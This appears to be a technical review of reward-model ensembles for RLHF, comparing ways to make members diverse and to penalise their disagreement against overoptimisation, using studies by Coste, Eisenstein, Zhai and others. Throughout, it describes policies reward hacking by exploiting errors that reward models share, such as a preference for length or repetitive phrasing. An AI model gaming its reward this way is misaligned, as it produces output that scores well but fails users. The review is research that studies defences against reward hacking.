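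The three tasks were TL;DR, Helpfulness and XSum/NLI. In TL;DR the policy summarised Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness it wrote the next reply in a conversation with an assistant. Both tasks used human preference pairs. In XSum/NLI the policy was rewarded for news summaries that were factually consistent with the article, and the reward models learned from labels on single examples. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model for the two summarisation tasks and a small PaLM 2 model for Helpfulness.

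The reward models in each group of 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. Average accuracy ranged from 65.8% for the smallest TL;DR models to 91.3% for the largest XSum/NLI models, but the standard deviation within each group was only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

Their choices were much less alike. The table gives how often two reward models picked the same response from 16 candidates, where chance would give 6%:

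| Reward model size | TL;DR, different pretraining | TL;DR, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 45% | 70% | 41% | 62% |
| 770 million | 39% | 65% | 41% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time at every model size. Those that shared a pretrained model agreed more often, which is consistent with the wide-network argument, but the increase was smaller at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million.

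The scores suggest that the best candidates were not nearly tied, so it matters which one a reward model chooses. On TL;DR, when a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 points over a single sample. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 1.68 when scored by those from other pretraining runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the pretraining seed changed. The share was also about a quarter when choosing between two summaries, so choosing from more summaries increased the disputed gain only in proportion to the total.

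Reinforcement learning can move the policy further from its starting point. During RLHF on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most of all with a weak KL penalty and between reward models from different pretraining runs. This fits the idea that unfamiliar responses produce disagreement, but the disagreement penalty uses the standard deviation of the scores, not their rank correlation. If a policy's five summaries become more alike, small differences decide their ranking, so the correlation can fall without the standard deviation rising.

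These reward models are small and old by current standards, but more recent ones also share many of their errors. In a test in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), averaging four recent reward models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would.

### Disagreement does not measure distance

The standard deviation may not reliably measure how far a response lies from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call an uncertainty estimate distance-aware if it rises steadily with that distance. They argue that ordinary neural network classifiers lack this property because their confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, and an input can be far from both that boundary and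 all the training data. In their two-dimensional tests, ensembles gave low uncertainty to a cluster of points far from the training data.

Part of this problem is specific to classifiers, which turn raw scores into probabilities. If five networks give an input raw scores of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, all five probabilities are above 99.7%, so the disagreement almost disappears. A reward ensemble uses the raw scores, whose standard deviation is 1.4. But their mean is 8, so the penalised reward with k = 1 is still 6.6. The danger for rewards is therefore the same as in the length example, where the standard deviation grows too slowly compared with the mean.

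Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move its responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They cite *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) for the claim that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the data, but some of that paper's results are more favourable to ensembles. Networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed more about letters that looked unlike digits, and agreed most about the letter I, which resembles a 1.

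Other tests also gave mixed results. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) trained ensembles on 1,000 small photographs. Their uncertainty rose with distance from the training set, as it should, but their probabilities remained miscalibrated. Liu and colleagues themselves found that ensembles did well on realistic benchmarks. In one, language models had to recognise requests outside the 150 services they were trained on. An ensemble of ten scored 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect, against 0.76 for a single model and 0.88 for Liu and colleagues' distance-aware method.

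None of these benchmarks involves optimisation, so their unfamiliar inputs (letters, photographs or requests) were not selected for high scores. In RLHF, training moves the policy towards whatever raises the reward, which favours features the ensemble members agree on, such as length, over those they disagree on, such as emoji. Good results on the benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about RLHF.

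*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement "contains no explicit comparison with the training inputs". Only testing can therefore establish whether disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement between reward models rose as the responses' distance from their training data fell. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy on preference pairs, with increasingly strong penalties for moving away from the starting model, then optimised each against the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. From the least to the most restricted policy, the average standard deviation of the scores rose from 1.80 to 2.09, while the distance fell from 0.175 to 0.163. This evidence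 is weak because there were only three policies, and distance was measured to the average of a sample of training examples, which can be far from every actual example. The paper's conclusion also contradicts its measurements by describing the restricted policies' responses as further from the data.

The formula √(z'H⁻¹z) does depend on the training data, through H, but it has not consistently outperformed ensembles. *RewardUQ* compared it with several kinds of ensemble, using Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of up to 8 billion that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Methods scored higher for being confident when right and lower for being confident when wrong. The formula came first in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks on a shared language model beat it on one of the three training datasets. The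 choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. *RewardUQ* tested only on fixed benchmark responses and did not train a policy against the reward models.

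## Making the ensemble members differ

Ensemble members differ only in what the developer changes between training runs. If five reward models start from the same weights and see the same preference pairs in the same order, they end up identical, and the standard deviation of their scores is zero for every response. Initialising each output layer with a different random seed lets the members weigh the language model's features differently. But if those features make an evasive answer look like a careful one, every member can make the same mistake. Other sources of difference have the same limit, because each can reveal only the errors that depend on what varies between members.

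The table lists the usual options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| What varies | What the members share | Cost of each extra member |
|---|---|---|
| Output head | Language model, preference data | A few thousand weights or a small network |
| Low-rank adapter and head | Most of the language model's weights, preference data | Roughly 1% more weights, and another pass through the model to score each response |
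| Fine-tuning seed | Starting weights, preference data | A fine-tuning run and a full copy in memory |
| Sample of preference data | Starting weights, labellers | The same, with fewer distinct pairs per member |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, text corpus, preference data | A pretraining run as well |
| Model family | Usually the preference data, and probably much of the pretraining text | As above, unless a suitable model is already public |

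### Heads and adapters

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ensemble designs. If the language model has T weights and an output head has L, M separate reward models need M(T + L) weights, whereas M heads on one shared model need T + ML. With three members, a 7-billion-parameter model and two bytes per weight, separate models take about 42 gigabytes and a shared model with three heads takes about 14.

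Attaching all the heads to one language model also saves computation, because the model processes each response once and every head uses the same output. If the developer freezes the language model, they can store its outputs for the training pairs and reuse them. But all members then score a response from the same features, whether or not the model is frozen. Zhang and colleagues trained the shared model together with its heads, and they still warn that sharing it may considerably limit the members' diversity.

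Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each member change the language model slightly. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds a product BA, where A has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Because the adapters alter the model's internal calculations, each member needs its own pass through the model. LoRA therefore saves memory but little of the computation needed to score responses.

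Adapters also start out very alike. The standard method fills A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and no adapter has any effect until training begins. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone did not work well on a model with no training in reward prediction. They first trained the whole shared model with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained separate adapters on another. That made the members better, but it meant they shared a first stage of reward training as well as pretraining.

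In best-of-n sampling with a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy, three adapters did about as well as three separate reward models. Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with the separate models, which needed too much memory. Policies trained with PPO against the adapters scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, against 4.20 for shared heads, but the stated uncertainty was about 0.1 for each. Most of these tests used the mean score. Performance was similar when a multiple of the standard deviation was also subtracted, so the results are better evidence about averaging than about the value of penalising disagreement.

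### Seeds, resampled data and an early negative result

Fine-tuning each member separately lets all its weights change, but the compute needed for training and scoring grows in proportion to the number of members. In *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), training four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters each took about four hours, compared with about one hour for a single model, and scoring a batch of responses took 4.04 times as long.

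Resampling the preference data also makes the members differ, without adding parameters. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave every preference pair a weight of either 2 or 0 for each member, with equal probability, and kept those weights throughout training. Each member therefore learned from about half the pairs, and any two members had about half of their pairs in common. This can expose errors that depend on which pairs were sampled, but not a bias that runs through all the labels, such as a general preference for longer answers, because every half contains it. Training on less data also makes each member less accurate on its own.

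Gleave and Irving built their ensembles by copying one pretrained model, giving each copy a random output layer and fine-tuning all its weights on resampled data. They first tested whether disagreement could help with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random from a pool of human comparisons between summaries and took the label for one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the pair on which a 417-million-parameter ensemble disagreed most gave reward models no more accurate than choosing at random.

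That result alone does not show that the disagreement was uninformative, because the pairs might all have been about equally useful. To test the disagreement directly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset, used its predicted probabilities to generate new labels, and trained ensembles on some of those labels. They knew the oracle's probabilities exactly, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair and compare it with the variance of the members' predictions.

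The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, which Gleave and Irving interpret as disagreement explaining about 13% of the variance in error. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, and they speculated that thousands of members might be enough. Resampling the data seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but it was poor at identifying which predictions were wrong.

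Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was responsible for these results. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what pretraining has learned, which also keeps the members close to one another. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead. They did not test this explanation, and their evidence comes from one task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. They also measured disagreement about preference probabilities on existing summaries, not about the scores of responses that a policy had learned to produce.

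### Different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues later tested the suspected cause, using the separately pretrained T5 models described earlier. They compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. For each Reddit post, best-of-n sampling chose among 64 summaries by the members' mean score. A larger T5 reward model then judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimised policy:

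| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

In this test, how the ensemble members differed mattered more than how their scores were combined. At every size, varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble. At 3 billion parameters, subtracting the standard deviation changed little, giving 89.5% for the pretraining seeds and 87.2% for the fine-tuning seeds.

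The judge had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it might share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at 3 billion parameters, using as the judge PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds again did better on the summarisation task. On the helpful-reply task, with 32 candidates to choose from, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly.

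The table also shows that a single reward model can match or beat an ensemble with more parameters in total. Five 770-million-parameter models from separate pretraining runs, with 3.85 billion parameters between them, did no better than one 3-billion-parameter model. Five of the smallest models, with 1.1 billion in total, did clearly worse than one 770-million-parameter model. A developer who only wants a better average score may therefore do as well by training one larger reward model, so the case for the ensemble depends on its disagreement being useful in itself.

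Pretraining five language models is too expensive for most developers. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 models they pretrained, which makes further experiments cheaper. Developers can also fine-tune public models from several families, which differ in architecture and tokenization as well as pretraining. However, the members' scores may then have very different scales, and a weaker model's mistakes can add disagreement about good responses. The members may also make the same errors, since models from different companies may have learned from much the same web text and preference datasets. The recent reward models that Afrin and Shihab tested shared many of their errors.

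### Training adapters to differ

Zhai and colleagues tried to make LoRA adapters more varied by rewarding differences between them during training. Their method, UP-RLHF, stacks the A matrices of all the members into one tall matrix. If the adapters are identical, this matrix has no more independent rows than a single member's A matrix, but if they differ, all of its rows can be independent. The number of independent rows is the matrix's rank, which is hard to optimise directly, so they used the nuclear norm instead. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far it stretches inputs in different directions.

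The method divides the nuclear norm by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that enlarging the weights does not increase the ratio. Suppose two members each have a one-row adapter. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 1, and the ratio is 2/√2, or 1.41. With five one-row adapters, the ratio can reach √5, or 2.24. Training increases this ratio while fitting the preference data.

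The ratio measures differences between weights, not between scores. The A matrices determine which features of a response each adapter uses, but two adapters can use different features and still produce the same reward, for example if both features correlate with the response's length.

Zhai and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry term of the training loss using the members' average score, so it does not require each member to fit the preferences separately. In a set of linear reward models, such a loss would give every member the same gradient. In the earlier example with length and emoji, the five slopes for length would all move by the same amount and stay as far apart as they began, even though the data contained plenty of evidence about length. Disagreement would therefore no longer indicate a lack of data. LoRA members are not linear, so the effect may be smaller in practice, but training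 each member on its own loss would avoid it.

The diversity term improved accuracy on held-out preferences only slightly. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model, accuracy was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble of five and 72.0% for the diverse one. With a model of about 350 million parameters, the two ensembles were equally accurate. They differed more clearly during reinforcement learning. As the policy moved away from its starting model, the ordinary ensemble's disagreement rose rapidly until the KL divergence reached about 50, and beyond that point it hardly distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimised policy. The diverse ensemble's disagreement kept rising gradually.

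UP-RLHF then penalises this disagreement separately from the KL divergence. PPO optimises the mean score minus the standard deviation penalty. Training also directly minimises a second loss, which penalises the squared log-ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the starting model's. The square is never negative, so unlike the usual KL term, it cannot become a bonus.

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on summarisation with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, reward models of about 350 million parameters and a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. The policy still overoptimised when it was trained only on the diverse ensemble's mean score. Adding the disagreement penalty limited the standard deviation and eliminated the fall in the gold score across four random seeds. This is fairly direct evidence that the penalty works, though it comes from one task and small models.

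UP-RLHF also reached higher gold scores than ordinary RLHF, both on this task and in question answering with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Those comparisons are harder to interpret because UP-RLHF changed the ensemble, the penalty and the form of the KL term together. They show that the method can work without full copies of the reward model. With adapters, it trained only 4.53% of the smaller reward model's parameters and 1.25% of the larger one's. Calculating the nuclear norm takes extra time during reward model training.

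### Averaging the weights instead

Another way to reduce the memory and computation an ensemble needs is to merge its reward models into one after training. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several copies of the same pretrained model and averaged their weights. The merged model needs no more memory or computation than a single reward model, however many copies were averaged.

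Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly, but it can work when the two share their pretraining, because fine-tuning then leaves their weights close enough together. Ramé and colleagues found that interpolating between the weights of two such reward models gave a model at least as accurate as the same interpolation between their accuracies. The members could differ in data order, learning rate, dropout, and which checkpoint from an earlier stage of fine-tuning they started from. They could not come from different pretraining runs, although that kind of variety helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

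A short calculation shows what the merged model keeps and loses. Let w̄ be the average of the members' weights wᵢ. If they are all close together, member i's score for a response is approximately

r(wᵢ) ≈ r(w̄) + g · (wᵢ − w̄)

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, at w̄. The differences wᵢ − w̄ average to zero, so the members' mean score is approximately r(w̄), the score from the merged model. Their disagreement is the standard deviation of the terms g · (wᵢ − w̄), and the merged model no longer contains the separate wᵢ needed to calculate it. Merging is therefore a cheap substitute for the plain mean. A developer who wants to subtract the standard deviation has to keep the members.

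The merged reward can still be harder to hack than a single reward model. In a summarisation task, an AI judge preferred the policy trained with WARM to one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The same judge had labelled the reward models' training data, so the result does not test whether those labels matched what people wanted. Merging more reward models delayed the eventual fall in quality during training. Ramé and colleagues also found that averaging the models' weights reduced memorisation of wrong labels, but averaging their scores did not.

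Fu and Xue's method, UMM-RM, also produces a single model, but its variety comes from components within that model. They copied the feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts". One was always active, and a router chose among the other seven for each piece of text. After training on preferences, they merged the experts into ordinary layers, with the always-active expert given 75% of the weight and the others sharing the rest in learned proportions. Training took about two hours, compared with four for the four-model ensemble, and the merged model scored text as fast as a single ordinary model.

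With 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, the best version of UMM-RM generally gave higher gold scores during PPO than WARM or the mean, worst-case and variance-penalised rewards, but the gold score still fell after its peak. A language model judge preferred the UMM-RM policy's responses to the variance-penalised policy's in 23.9% of cases and the variance-penalised policy's in 13.7%, and the rest were ties. UMM-RM's experts contribute to a shared calculation and never give separate scores, so there is no disagreement to penalise even before merging.

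### Comparisons of uncertainty estimates in 2026

*RewardUQ* compared the low-compute designs with one another and with the single-model formula described earlier. It included small networks on a frozen language model, LoRA ensembles, and Monte Carlo dropout, which scores each response several times with one model, switching off random parts of it each time. It counted a preference prediction as confident if the ranges around the two responses' scores did not overlap.

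No method was consistently best. The starting model mattered most for methods that froze the language model. These methods did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which could adapt the model's features to the task. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' experience with adapters. Most earlier work had started from general models, so *RewardUQ* recommends trying reward-trained ones, but ensemble members that start from the same reward model may also inherit its errors. The paper's benchmark tests cannot measure how much these inherited errors matter during reinforcement learning.

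In June 2026, Pan, Yang and colleagues tested ensembles against a wider range of alternatives in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They argue that ensembles are too resource-intensive for large models in online RLHF. Their own method, UARM, uses one reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating a response would receive. It measures uncertainty by the width of the predicted range, calibrated on held-out ratings.

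For each method, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured how well the predicted rewards matched the actual ratings. They used three datasets and reported R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average rating. The last column gives the mean squared error on HelpSteer, where lower is better:

| Method | HelpSteer R² | UltraFeedback R² | PKU-SafeRLHF R² | HelpSteer error |
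|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 | 0.611 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 | 0.437 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 | 0.433 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.462 | 0.710 | 0.905 | 0.476 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 | 0.387 |

R² was only modestly higher on the half selected by the deep ensemble, which consists of separately trained networks, than on a random half. But on HelpSteer the deep ensemble had a smaller error than the packed ensemble, which fits several smaller networks into one and had the higher R². The two measures can conflict because R² also depends on how much the ratings vary within the half each method selects. UARM was best on both measures. The deep ensemble's weakness is less clear than its R² suggests.

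The width of UARM's range also measures something different from disagreement between members. It can be large because raters differ about a response, even when the model has plenty of data, so it mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. Pan and colleagues propose using the width to reduce the influence of uncertain rewards during reinforcement learning, and they credit the method with reducing reward hacking. But they report results only from fixed datasets and leave broader tests in online RLHF to future work. They also acknowledge that the calibration may become unreliable once the policy moves far from the training data.

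## What happens when a policy is trained on the penalised reward

Testing how well an ensemble resists exploitation requires optimising a policy against it, rather than scoring fixed responses, and then judging the policy's responses by some other standard. Most experiments of this kind have found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, but the results are much less consistent on whether subtracting the members' disagreement improves on averaging their scores.

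### A test with a gold reward model

The most favourable evidence comes from a 2023 study by Coste and colleagues. They took their prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for testing RLHF methods, and first fine-tuned their 1.4-billion-parameter policy on 10,000 example answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each prompt, and the 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled which was better. They kept one copy of the data with these labels and flipped 25% of the labels in another, to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

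Each ensemble had five members, which were trained on the same 46,000 prompts and labels, including the flipped labels. They differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The members predicted 60–75% of held-out labels correctly. Coste and colleagues compared the average result from single reward models with three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the worst-case reward and the variance-penalised reward. They did not test the mean minus the standard deviation, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

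The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score. Choosing the best of 12,500 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. The experiments compared three ensemble rules: the plain mean and two conservative rules, the worst-case and variance-penalised rewards. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three reached a higher final gold score than the average single reward model, by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the plain mean but not under the two conservative rules. Overoptimisation was hard to produce in best-of-n sampling with correct labels, so the noisy case is more informative.

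The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. Win rates are clearer. With 44-million-parameter reward models, noisy labels and 12,500 candidates, the response chosen by the mean beat the one chosen by a single reward model 57.8% of the time. The variance-penalised reward's choice won 58.2% of the time, and the worst-case reward's choice won 58.3%. The mean had overoptimised by that point, but the decline had made very little difference to its win rate.

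The penalty added more in reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates against single reward models for the smallest and largest members, again with noisy labels:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance-penalised | PPO, mean | PPO, variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

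With PPO, averaging five of the smallest reward models was hardly better than using one of them, so nearly all of the ensemble's advantage came from the penalty. These figures varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single reward model was used for comparison, so the gaps of 7 and 8 points are probably real but not precisely measured.

### How robust the result was

Most of the PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. Coste and colleagues extended one comparison to 10,000, with 44-million-parameter reward models, noisy labels and a small KL penalty, and the gold score under the ensemble rules stayed close to its best. They concluded that ensembles remove the need to stop training early, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one configuration. The results also held when they flipped 35% of the labels, and the ensembles kept their advantage with larger reward models and more preference data. The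 policy learned more slowly from the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, so they trained it for 6,000 steps. The gap between the ensembles and the single models was clearer in this longer run.

Going from three ensemble members to four made a noticeable difference to the final gold score, but adding a fifth usually made little. Most reasonable values of the penalty coefficient worked about equally well, so the variance penalty may need less tuning than its sensitivity to the scale of the scores suggests. However, all these ensembles came from the same kind of model and data, so their scores probably had similar scales.

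The members' disagreement also changed during training as the theory predicts. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO maximised the mean, but rose by only about 20% when it maximised the variance-penalised reward with a coefficient of 0.1. The standard deviation rose by about 58% and 10% respectively. With correct labels, the variance started much lower and almost tripled when PPO maximised the mean. The policy seems to move towards responses on which the members disagree if nothing discourages it. But a variance penalty would keep the variance down even if disagreement were unrelated to quality, so the gold score is what shows whether the penalty helps.

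In the sample answers, the penalty reduced repetition but did not prevent factual errors. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly called the airport "a major hub" in nearly identical sentences. The policy trained on the variance-penalised reward repeated itself less, but it placed Seattle–Tacoma airport 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of the centre. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy makes such mistakes with or without the penalty, and reward models this small cannot reliably correct them.

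### The interaction with the KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules did not prevent overoptimisation in PPO. They gave higher final gold scores than the mean or a single reward model, but the gold score still declined. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the decline disappeared without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop the decline, and a penalty that strong kept the policy's gold score well below what it could otherwise have reached. With noisy labels, the plain mean gave its best final result at 0.1, ten times the coefficient that suited the conservative rules.

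A short calculation shows why the two penalties work well together. If training reached its optimum, the KL penalty would make the policy's probability for each response proportional to

π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model, R is the reward and β is the KL coefficient. With the penalised reward, R = μ − kσ. Take two responses that the starting model considers equally likely. Their mean scores are the same, but their standard deviations differ by 0.5. With k = 1, the less disputed response becomes e^(0.5/β) times as likely as the other. The factor is about 12 when β = 0.2, and about 5 × 10²¹ when β = 0.01. A small KL coefficient therefore lets the disagreement penalty decide between the responses almost completely.

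A small KL coefficient also lets the policy exploit errors on which the ensemble members agree. If all of them overrate a response by one point, the optimal policy raises its relative probability by a factor of about 150 at β = 0.2 and by more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. Only the KL penalty restrains such a response, and at β = 0.01 it does so very weakly. PPO moves in small steps and stops long before reaching the optimum, so the success of the small coefficient must depend partly on the length of training as well as on the ensemble. The run of 10,000 steps is reassuring, but it does not show what would happen at convergence.

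### A test with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues did test the mean minus the standard deviation, with k = 1, and found little benefit from it. They used the ensembles described earlier, with five members trained on human preferences and a larger T5 reward model as the judge. For best-of-n sampling, with 64 candidates for the summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and 32 for the assistant's replies (Helpfulness), the table shows how many percentage points the penalty added to the win rate of the plain mean:

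| Task | What varied between members | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Fine-tuning seed | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| TL;DR | Pretraining seed | +1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Helpfulness | Fine-tuning seed | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Helpfulness | Pretraining seed | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.9 |

The penalty helped slightly with the smallest summarisation models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem. On Helpfulness, it lowered the win rate in all six comparisons, with the biggest drops for the largest reward models. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance, but the losses at 3 billion parameters are large compared with the gains from using an ensemble. Averaging five separately pretrained models raised the win rate from 77.9% for a single model to 81.6%, and subtracting the standard deviation then lowered it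 to 79.7%, removing about half of the gain.

The worst-case reward usually did even worse on Helpfulness. With an ensemble of 220-million-parameter reward models that shared a pretraining run, the policy trained on it won 72.5% of comparisons, slightly fewer than the policy trained on a single reward model (72.7%).

Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the ensembles. For each reward, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of several KL coefficients. These are the average scores that the larger reward model gave to the Helpfulness policies trained with the smallest members:

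| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

With the weakest KL penalty, every policy scored worse than with a stronger one. Ensembles reduced the drop, but the disagreement penalty did not prevent it. The disagreement penalty helped slightly when the ensemble members shared a pretraining run and hurt when they did not. If more varied members made disagreement more informative, one would expect the opposite. The table compares policies at the same KL coefficient, not the same KL divergence, so part of each difference may come from how far the policy moved from the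 reference policy.

Summarisation followed a similar pattern. When the ensemble used the smallest reward models, each pretrained separately, reducing the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the average score from −0.34 to −0.82 under the mean and from −0.25 to −0.96 under the penalised reward. With 3-billion-parameter models, also pretrained separately, the score was still rising at the weakest KL penalty on both tasks, with or without the disagreement penalty. Better and more varied reward models delayed overoptimisation more reliably than the choice of how to combine their scores.

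### Why the two studies disagree

The two sets of results conflict mainly over reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, they are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues saw the ensemble mean overoptimise when they searched up to 12,500 candidates, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64 candidates, or about 3.2 nats. A weaker search causes less overoptimisation for a conservative rule to prevent. Even after the stronger search, the mean's win rate with 44-million-parameter ensemble members was within half a point of the conservative rules'.

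The labels are probably a large part of the explanation. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which matched the amount of disagreement among human annotators but made the errors unrelated to length, format or any other feature of the response. Five reward models are unlikely to learn the same bias from such errors, so much of the damage is likely to show up as disagreement. Human judgements can consistently favour superficial features, and all five models can learn those preferences.

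The source of the training responses also differed. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on responses from the starting policy. The responses in the Helpfulness data came from a separate 52-billion-parameter model, so the policy's responses may have been somewhat unfamiliar to reward models trained on them before reinforcement learning began.

The two evaluators also had different weaknesses. Coste and colleagues' gold reward model had produced the labels, so the ensemble members were trained to match it. It could not reveal a hack that human labellers would wrongly reward. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator could share the ensemble members' errors, which would make the ensembles look better than they were. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 as the judge instead, they saw more reward hacking during reinforcement learning. An overly strict evaluator is therefore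 unlikely to explain why their results were more negative than those of Coste and colleagues.

Training length, like the labels, could help explain why the two papers' results differ. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient, roughly to convergence. Coste and colleagues mostly trained for 3,000 steps and plotted the policy's score against its KL divergence during training. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy in the middle of training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its current divergence. If so, it may not have found the worst hacks either. However, step counts are not directly comparable between different models and PPO settings, and the 10,000-step run counts against this explanation, though only in one configuration.

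The unreliability of individual members does not fully explain when the penalty helps most. The penalty helped with the noisy labels in one study and with the smallest summarisation models in the other, which predicted only 65.8% of held-out preferences. But the smallest Helpfulness models were hardly more accurate, at 66.7%, and the penalty made their results slightly worse in best-of-n sampling. Neither study changed the labels, the evaluator and the length of training one at a time, so their relative importance remains unknown. In later summarisation experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the penalty eliminated the fall in the gold score, but these experiments also used a gold reward model and so do not resolve the question about human preferences.

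### Using the variance to control the KL penalty

In 2025, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* tried a different use of disagreement. It left the mean score alone and multiplied the KL term by the variance, so that a response earned

μ − βσ² log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Making a response more likely than it was under the starting model therefore costs more when the members disagree about it. This is gentler than subtracting the disagreement. Setting the derivative of the average reward to zero gives the optimal policy

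π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp((μ − ν)/(βσ²) − 1)

where ν is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. As the variance of one response grows, the exponent approaches −1, and the response keeps about 37% of its original probability. Under a subtracted penalty, its probability would approach zero. (The paper's own formula omits ν. That would be harmless if every response had the same variance, but here ν is divided by a variance that differs between responses.)

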